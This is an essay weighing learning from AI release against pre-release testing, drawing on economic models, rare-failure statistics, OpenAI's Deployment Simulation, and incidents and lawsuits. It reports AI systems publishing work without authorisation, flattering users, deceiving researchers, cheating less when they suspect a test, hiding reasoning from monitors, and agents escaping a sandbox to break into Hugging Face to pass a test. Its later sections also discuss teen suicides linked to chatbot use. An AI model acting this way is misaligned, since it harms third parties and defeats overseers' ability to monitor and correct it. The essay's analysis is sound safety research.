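In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes instead that people find out about harm only by using AI. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The planner initially believes AI is harmful with probability *μ*. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so adopting AI in 30% of the economy gives a 30% chance of finding out.

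If the planner can reverse the decision, the best choice is to adopt AI everywhere or nowhere. Full adoption pays when

*μ* ≤ (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*),

where *δ* is the weight the planner gives to the second period. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expression for the payoff gives a plus.)

With a benefit of 1, a damage of 6 and a weight of 0.9, a planner who could not learn would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 16.7%. A planner who learns from use should accept a chance of up to 27.5%. It is rational for this planner to adopt a technology that will probably disappoint in the short run, because the planner can drop it if it proves harmful and keep it otherwise.

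The planner is more careful when harm cannot be undone. With the same numbers, full adoption is best only if the chance of harm is below 9.5%. At 16.7% the planner should adopt AI in half of the economy, and above about 19% it should not adopt AI at all. Gans compares these choices with those of a planner who cannot learn, and also considers learning in a laboratory. He calls a planner optimistic if AI looks worthwhile on average before anyone has learned anything.

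| How people learn about harm | If adoption can be reversed | If adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

This is probably the best formal support for the release-to-learn argument, and it isn't limited to reversible harms. Even when adoption is permanent, a moderately pessimistic planner may adopt a little in order to learn. But this planner has no other way to learn. Similarly, in the illustrative calculation, releasing now is better than waiting when the tests reveal nothing, but much worse when they reveal the truth.

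Gans was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he compared to the harms people had feared from the internet. He also assumed that full adoption always exposes a harmful technology by the end of the first period. In both his model and Acemoglu and Lensman's, the absence of observed harm counts as evidence of safety. That is sensible for a technology that cannot hide its faults, but not for an AI system that behaves well until it would gain from misbehaving. The planner would grow more confident in such a system each year and adopt more of it.

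### Warning signs

OpenAI's 2025 statement of principles describes risks ranging from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". OpenAI can acknowledge that last risk and still defend learning by deployment if developers can expect a warning before an irrecoverable failure.

There is a good case that developers can learn to align later systems from the failures of earlier ones. If abilities grow gradually, the first systems that try to deceive people or escape their control will be bad at it, and people will catch them. Developers will then have made many attempts at aligning AI, each providing evidence about the next, before the first critical try, when one system or all of them together could overpower humanity. Carlsmith agrees that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe, including failed AI takeover attempts. OpenAI's change of rules after the Hugging Face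 break-in fits this, but that incident began in an internal test, so it supports the hope of early warnings more than it supports early release.

Even so, a model that judged its chances well might cooperate while a takeover had a 5% or even a 40% chance of success, then attempt one at 90%. But people would get no warning only if every model with such goals were patient and judged its chances well. This seems unlikely for the earliest models, so there will probably be some warnings. The greater danger may be that developers train a model not to repeat the behaviour they caught and end up with one that hides it better.

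Mowshowitz doubts that progress has been as smooth as OpenAI describes. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), and deep research as releases that felt like jumps. He expects the most important jumps to come when safety methods stop working or when their failure becomes much more dangerous. Both could well happen at once, since greater capability would cause both. He also warns that people will respond too late to exponential growth if they respond only in proportion to the effects they can already see.

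Warning signs are a fair answer to someone who thinks that the first serious failure of AI must leave no chance to recover. They are a weaker answer to the worry about hidden goals, because the most dangerous model might give none. They also protect people only if the developer is willing to stop when it sees one.

### Evidence lost by waiting

A developer that releases nothing but keeps building more powerful models in private will reach the dangerous ones knowing less about how AI behaves when millions of people use it. This objection applies to Soares, who told Altman that he was in favour of developers moving their AGI research behind closed doors. Gans's pessimistic planner adopts a little irreversible AI in order to learn, so the objection can hold even when mistakes are permanent.

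Yudkowsky's own reasoning strengthens the case for iterative deployment. He estimated that about two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If he is right, one company's caution only delays the danger, and it would be unfortunate to learn nothing during the delay.

But people can also learn by studying models already in public use, including how they work inside, and by testing a new model before release. In the illustrative calculation, the tests would have to find very little. Soares wanted capabilities to advance more slowly while researchers caught up, which would not leave developers more ignorant when they reached dangerous systems.

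A developer can learn a lot about cheating and bad advice from how students use a chatbot, but very little about whether a much stronger model would resist being switched off. The evidence lost by waiting is therefore a good reason to release models whose likely failures are everyday ones, but it does little to justify releasing a model to find out about dangers nobody understands.

### Small steps

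The strongest reply is that developers can keep each step small enough to survive. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, accepts that the unintended consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse. He recommends more small-scale experiments rather than a pause, so that people find the harms "when it is still possible to limit their damage". Mowshowitz thinks a developer can responsibly move much faster if it keeps control of the model's weights, because it then has better options if something goes wrong.

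Starting with a small release works only if a smaller release does less harm. Suppose the developer in the illustrative calculation gives 1% of its users access for six months, and their experience reveals whether the system is harmful. If the harm is permanent but only 1% as large, this plan is worth about 102.1, almost as much as perfect testing. If a single user is enough to set off the whole harm, the plan is worth only 42.7, less than releasing the system to everyone at once, because the developer takes the full risk and gives up most of the first six months' benefits.

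Bad advice and unfair decisions belong to the first kind, since releasing a model to a hundredth of the users causes roughly a hundredth of the harm. A model that could help one person start an epidemic, or that could copy itself to computers outside the developer's control, belongs to the second. For such a model, who gets access and what the safeguards are matter much more than how many people get it first. The developer also has to know which kind of danger it faces before it gives any users access, and it can find out only by testing the model or studying it in some other way.

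Carlsmith thinks it likely that, if development continues unabated, some group of AI systems will eventually be able to take over by working together, even if none of them could do so alone. People may need AI to defend their computers against AI hackers, supervise other AI and match their rivals' armies. Each of these steps could be sensible on its own, but together they would give AI more and more power. Systems that never communicated could have a similar effect if many of them sought power within a short time, for instance during a war.

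Reversing any one step may still be possible at that stage. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that a process can be critical because people will not stop it, even if they could. Gans describes a milder version in nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons led the industry to pass over safer designs. By the time an AI technology proves harmful, he warns, it may have advanced so far that nobody can easily switch to another. He recommends that governments fund research into alternatives before they need them. Carlsmith would keep some defences independent of AI agents and look for ways to prevent AI systems from coordinating. Both proposals require work before the harm appears, and a company that studies only its own latest release has little reason to do that work.

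## Whether real use reveals risks that tests miss

Real use does reveal risks that tests miss, as the release-to-learn argument requires. Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size, and people use models in ways no tester thought of. But a developer doesn't necessarily have to release a model to the public to find these risks. In the best-documented cases, a few monitored users or one more test would probably have been enough.

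### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a developer tests it on *n* conversations drawn at random from real use. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so a developer that sees no failure in *n* tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

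| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in a billion messages | Chance that the tests miss a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 5% |

A failure that happens once in a million messages will escape 10,000 tests 99% of the time, but it will happen about 1,000 times in a billion messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at Anthropic, reports that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

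The arithmetic applies to testers who choose conversations at random, but red teams pick requests they expect to cause trouble. If the one-in-a-million failure happens once in every thousand requests of a particular kind, 10,000 requests of that kind will almost certainly expose it. Real use is better at exposing such a failure only when testers don't know which kinds of requests to try.

The same arithmetic applies after release. A developer learns nothing from a thousand failures among a billion messages unless somebody notices them, and if it reads 10,000 of those messages at random, it has a 99% chance of missing every failure. It therefore has to rely on automated monitors or complaints. People complain when a chatbot insults them, but someone who got its help with a weapon has no reason to report it.

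The developer can find such a failure without releasing the model to all its users. About three million messages would make at least one occurrence very likely, and a company with 500 million weekly users could collect that many from 1% of them within a week. This is a good reason for a period of limited use before a wide release, but not for skipping any tests.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

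Jones and colleagues found a way to get more information from a small test. A language model can reply differently to the same query, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once might answer it on the five-hundredth attempt. They call the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers ordinarily try each query once and count a refusal as a pass. If they estimate the elicitation probability instead, they can distinguish a query that might work on a later attempt from one that never would.

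They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. First they convert each elicitation probability *q* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *q*), which rises as *q* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that for the highest scores the share *S* of queries above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

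log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set *S* to 1/*n* to estimate the score of the most dangerous of *n* queries, even when *n* is far larger than the number of queries tested.

To test this, the researchers had a model write large numbers of queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but such a forecast is more useful than knowing only that none of the 900 queries succeeded. In a broader set of forecasts of the most dangerous query, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also forecast fairly accurately how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to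 multiple-choice questions when developers gave it different instructions.

Jones and colleagues did not check the method at the scale of a real deployment. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, because generating billions to check a forecast would cost too much. They also assumed that the test queries resembled the ones people would later send, but attackers change their methods when the old ones fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later presented a different technique for measuring very small elicitation probabilities, and testers could use those measurements in their forecasts.

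Developers can sometimes estimate the rate of a failure they have never seen, which weakens the case for releasing a model only because some failures are too rare to appear in tests. But they must already know which failure to look for. Jones and colleagues suggest getting representative queries from past conversations or a small trial, so their method still needs some real use, if only of an earlier model or by a few people.

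### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI's first evidence that real use reveals unexpected risks came from GPT-3. The company had written its rules and built its detection systems around the dangers that researchers talked about most, such as political disinformation. But by March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

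OpenAI also limited the length of GPT-3's output, because people in earlier disinformation campaigns had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study with longer texts then showed that the limit had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

These discoveries were mostly about people's behavior. Testing GPT-3 in 2020 could have shown whether it would write an advertisement for a fake cure, but not how many customers would want it to. There is probably no full substitute for real use in learning what people will choose to do.

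Real use also helped OpenAI improve its tests. The company found existing academic test sets did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some measured only one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions although customers wanted prose. OpenAI built new measures, along with classifiers that sort text into categories such as hate speech, and used them to clean the training data for later models.

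OpenAI learned these things without a fully open release. Customers had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI removed only after it became more confident that it could catch misuse. The pilot study involved few customers.

### The long-running model of July 2026

With GPT-3, customers surprised OpenAI. The unreleased model that the company described in July 2026 surprised its own staff, although their requests were ordinary.

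In these failures, the model kept pursuing a task after meeting a restriction that would have made earlier models stop, and took actions that its user had not authorised. In one case it published its work on a public website despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work, but other people had already seen and used it.

OpenAI had designed its tests for models that worked for shorter periods, so the tests missed this, and adding more of the same kind would not have revealed it. Its safety controls also judged one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something its user would never have approved.

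Real use was informative here, but the evidence is less clear than OpenAI suggests. The unauthorised publication happened while OpenAI was running the model on a public benchmark for training a small language model efficiently. So a test exposed the failure, although it was designed to measure skill. If OpenAI's safety testing had included long, realistic tasks and monitored everything the model did, it might have found the same behaviour before staff started using the model.

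OpenAI could not easily have known that such tests were needed. Once it learned this, it wrote them and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the full sequence of the model's actions and can pause the work for the user to review. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In the several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

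All of this came from monitored use inside the company, so the episode does not show that public release was necessary. With hundreds of millions of users, the same failures would have happened more often, and on computers that OpenAI could not inspect.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI learned about a fault from the public. It began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts OpenAI published. The new version was so agreeable that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its second and fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that such behaviour could affect people's mental health and make them rely too heavily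 on the chatbot.

The update had gone through OpenAI's normal review. The automated tests generally looked good, including the ones for behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it.

OpenAI has expert testers who know its written standards for its models and spend a lot of time talking to each new version. A few of them said that this model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and user trial, so the company had to decide whether to hold it back because of a few experts' misgivings. It chose to launch, and later called that "the wrong call".

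OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the update. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes rate a reply highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI thought these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

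The episode at first appears to strongly support learning by release. OpenAI's tests and user trial missed the fault, but a few days of public use exposed it, and the company fixed it. In its account, OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it spot subtle problems.

But OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, its written standards discouraged it, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. An ordinary test would very likely have found the fault. Testers could have described a bad plan to both the old version and the new one, asked for an opinion, and compared the answers. They would not have needed millions of conversations, because the failure was not rare. Expert testers had sensed something wrong without looking for it.

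Real use also helped to cause the fault and then to hide it. The model had probably learned to flatter users from their clicks, and OpenAI overruled its experts because users in the A/B test reacted positively. The value of user feedback depends on what the company asks, and OpenAI had asked whether people liked the new version.

OpenAI's best defence is that it had not understood how much the fault would matter. Many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and the company had not focused its safety work on this. No test of the new version would have revealed this change in how people used ChatGPT, which, like the discoveries about GPT-3, was a fact about users. But people were already asking the old version for such advice, so OpenAI could have learned this without releasing anything new.

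The episode also complicates the case for requiring developers to finish their planned tests before release. OpenAI had completed its usual review, so such a rule would not have prevented the release. A better list of tests or more respect for the testers' judgement would have. OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its review, said that it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good, and planned an extra stage in which volunteers could try some updates first.

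### Replaying past conversations

Since then, OpenAI has developed a way to get some of the benefits of a release beforehand. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes the method, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes the model's last reply from each, and has an unreleased model write a new one. This tests the new model on the odd and badly worded requests that people really make, but no user sees its replies.

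Another AI model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. If OpenAI releases the model, it repeats the grading on real conversations to check its forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on the method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed. They left out business customers and, in the main study, users of OpenAI's coding tool.

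The figure OpenAI features most prominently, 92%, is the share of cases (12 of 13) in which the method correctly predicted the direction of change. Each case was a kind of forbidden content, such as hate speech, whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The count includes only the kinds of content that OpenAI's existing test also covers. That test, which uses requests that had provoked bad replies in the past, was right in 7 of the 13 cases. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where it had found no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a change in either direction. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the gap narrowed, with the method right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test right in 16.

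Most of these predictions were retrospective, and the researchers made forecasts without knowing the outcome only for GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts before its release in March 2026 and revised them in April, after improving the method but before looking at the results. They correctly forecast the direction of all four large changes that the existing test also covered. They were wrong about a fifth kind of content, replies that encourage emotional reliance on the chatbot. They forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate rose to 32.1.

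The method did less well at predicting exact rates. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, which is quite good, but for GPT-5.4 it did not clearly beat a forecast of no change. It came closer to the true rate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to how similarly GPT-5.4 and its predecessor behaved. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method was closer in 8.

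The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search for information. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that without them the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much developers can rely on the method for now.

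Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new kinds of misaligned behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit found it when they later simulated that model's release. They knew of no other new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT during the period, so the method has succeeded in its only such test, which was done in hindsight and involved a fairly common fault.

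The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it. For that reason, OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to red teaming and other targeted tests.

Deployment Simulation partly supports OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, because the method needs real conversations from earlier releases to test the next model. But it weakens the stronger claim that only release can show how a model behaves, since a company can replay a million of those conversations beforehand.

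Release still has an advantage when a new model lets people do new things, because old conversations contain requests that people thought an old model could handle. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence that the method would work after a sudden jump in capabilities. Like iterative deployment, the method is therefore most reliable when a new model closely resembles the old one.

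AI agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing, and testing an agent on real ones could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then asked another model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and a record of past responses, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

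Outsiders cannot easily repeat such tests, because developers generally do not share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in a companion post. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so an outside body without the company's data could still get a rough idea of a model's everyday faults before release.

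### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, expecting it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that during internal testing the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

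OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Beaumont called the decision a delay, while *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) treated it as a cancellation.

Here OpenAI found serious faults in a model without exposing the public to them. The faults concerned how an agent behaves over a long task, so they were the sort that, according to its doctrine, testing tends to miss. They resemble what the company had seen in its long-running model, so the tests it built from that experience may have helped find them. If so, OpenAI had used a limited deployment to improve its testing and then relied on the tests.

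Nobody knows how much harm the tests prevented, because the public never used the model. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, thought OpenAI was right to withhold it but noted that the company had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI may have been unusually cautious that month, since it had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier.

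In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but said that testing cannot show everything a model might do in a new situation. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the underlying problem. In the same piece, Baronchelli pointed out that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each agent alone, and that group size can change the outcome. A developer can test groups too, but it can hardly test every combination of agents that its customers and their competitors will run together.

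### Models that recognise tests

Tests are also less informative if models know when they are taking one. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It identified conventional tests correctly at least 98.9% of the time, often from obvious clues such as the format of an exam question. Without being asked, it raised the possibility of being tested in 26.8% of tests designed to see whether it would scheme against its developers, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

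The problem appears to be growing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Models sometimes act on the knowledge that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised that it was taking a particular test of finding obscure information online, and decoded the answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous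 version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author calls these results very tentative because they came from a couple of days' work, but a developer that saw only the 7% figure would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests gave an agent a long task and measured how it responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

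Telling the agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially improved its performance, and telling it an incorrect purpose made its performance substantially worse. Hsu and Arnesen think that models misbehave in some tests because they misunderstand what the tester wants. This fits the result for Fable 5.2, because the sentence added to its prompt also told the model that the benchmark was about its behaviour.

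These findings support learning from use, which shows how models behave when there are fewer signs of a test. But developers can get much of the same benefit by making tests more realistic. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of those in Deployment Simulation, so for ordinary chat the simulation was about as convincing as real use.

AISI's other findings are as much a problem for learning from use as for testing. It reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated escape attempts, recent models evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties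 that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

OpenAI's method depends on the same properties. Its graders read a model's written reasoning to detect misaligned behaviour in both simulated and real conversations. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders in their WildChat study, the average error for this kind of behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy could fall further with a model that deliberately conceals what it is doing, and the graders would then also miss more of its misbehaviour after release.

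## Whether harm can be noticed and undone in time

Releasing a model to learn from its use protects people only if someone notices the harm it does, traces it to the model, stops it and repairs the damage. A developer that does all four quickly keeps the consequences of its mistake small and learns from it. If it fails at any of them, it may still learn something that helps later users, but that doesn't help the people its model has already hurt.

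Speed matters too. Suppose a model does *h* units of harm a day, and the developer needs *a* days to notice, *b* days to find the cause and *c* days to stop it. If it can then repair a share *r* of the damage, the harm left over is

*h*(*a* + *b* + *c*)(1 − *r*).

Good monitoring shortens *a*, good records shorten *b*, and control over the model shortens *c*. Nothing raises *r* for someone who has died. The formula also underestimates harms that spread, such as an intrusion that moves from one computer to the next, because *h* grows while the developer is looking for the cause.

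The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was an easy case. OpenAI took three days to notice the fault and about two more to withdraw the update, though it could not undo whatever people had done on the model's advice.

### The lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they accuse the company of negligence, designing a defective product, and failing to warn people about it. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said a jury would consider whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race.

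Other plaintiffs blame iterative deployment itself. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that has brought many of the cases, says OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o without meaningful safety testing as part of a strategy of releasing powerful products and learning from what happens.

OpenAI squeezed its main tests of GPT-4o into a week. Those tests were for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and political persuasion, and none was meant to show what months of intimate conversation might do to a distressed teenager. To connect the short schedule with a death, the families would have to show that OpenAI would have used extra time to look for this danger. Their claim that the design was defective doesn't require them to show this.

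OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told the chatbot about years of earlier suicidal thoughts, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of service. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had not addressed the claim that it rushed GPT-4o to market.

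On both sides' accounts, there were warning signs, but they did not lead anyone to step in. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that self-harm flags on Adam's account increased tenfold while ChatGPT kept the conversation going. If OpenAI is right about the 100 referrals, its software also detected the danger repeatedly. A flag can protect a user only if it reaches a person who can act or triggers a rule that does.

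A rollback would not have helped either, because restoring an earlier model only works if that model was safe. Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, and when the company withdrew that update, it restored the previous version.

Monitoring can easily miss this kind of harm. It builds up over months, and each reply may look acceptable by itself. The company cannot see the worst effects, which happen away from the computer, and a user who has come to trust a chatbot is unlikely to report it. Many of the people affected were already in distress, so there is usually another possible cause for the harm.

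Statistics would not show whether ChatGPT had caused a small increase in suicides. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 were typical, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A 1% increase would mean 450 more deaths, but even with a complete count, an analyst could hardly distinguish it from ordinary year-to-year variation. OpenAI has no such count because it generally does not learn when a user dies.

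Families can also take a long time to find out what happened. Charbel Habib, an engineer in Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son in April 2026. The family then went three months without information while the police investigated the boy's devices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Habib alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after his son expressed suicidal thoughts. If he is right, OpenAI had still not fixed the kind of failure that the Raines had described in court almost eight months earlier. That would weaken the release-to-learn argument more than the first case did, because the argument is that a first failure is acceptable if it helps prevent the next one.

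People who are not users have even less influence. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, as soon as it learned of the situation, but Edelson, who also represents her, said the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ruled in less than one business day, by Edelson's count. Blocking an account is quick once somebody decides to do it, and the dispute is over how long OpenAI took to decide.

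The courts have not yet settled who is responsible. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits in San Francisco, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December the group had 33 cases, The San Francisco Focal reports. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from strict product liability, a rule that can hold even a careful maker responsible for a defect. The families reply that OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that design choices like this are product defects.

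In a separate case, a federal judge refused in April to pause a lawsuit against OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In October, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety. The states also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

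More than fifteen months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT caused the harm. OpenAI can change ChatGPT without waiting for a verdict, but a developer that waits for agreement on the cause will leave the model running for a long time.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to pass the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

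| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees signs of agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service and is running the tests again |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
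| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI had a warning about six weeks before the intrusion, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. They repaired the service and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. As in the Raines' account of ChatGPT, the information existed, but no one used it to stop the harm.

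OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Even so, the main problem seems to have been that OpenAI didn't use its monitors on these tests, which is easier to fix than monitors that fail to detect the danger.

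The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to notice the intrusion, which it detected within days with the help of AI. It shut the agents out, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that Hugging Face could not find out which model the attacker was using, or whether that model ran on a company's service or on the attacker's own computers. OpenAI worked out who was responsible four days after that announcement. If OpenAI had been less willing to investigate itself, Hugging Face might never have known.

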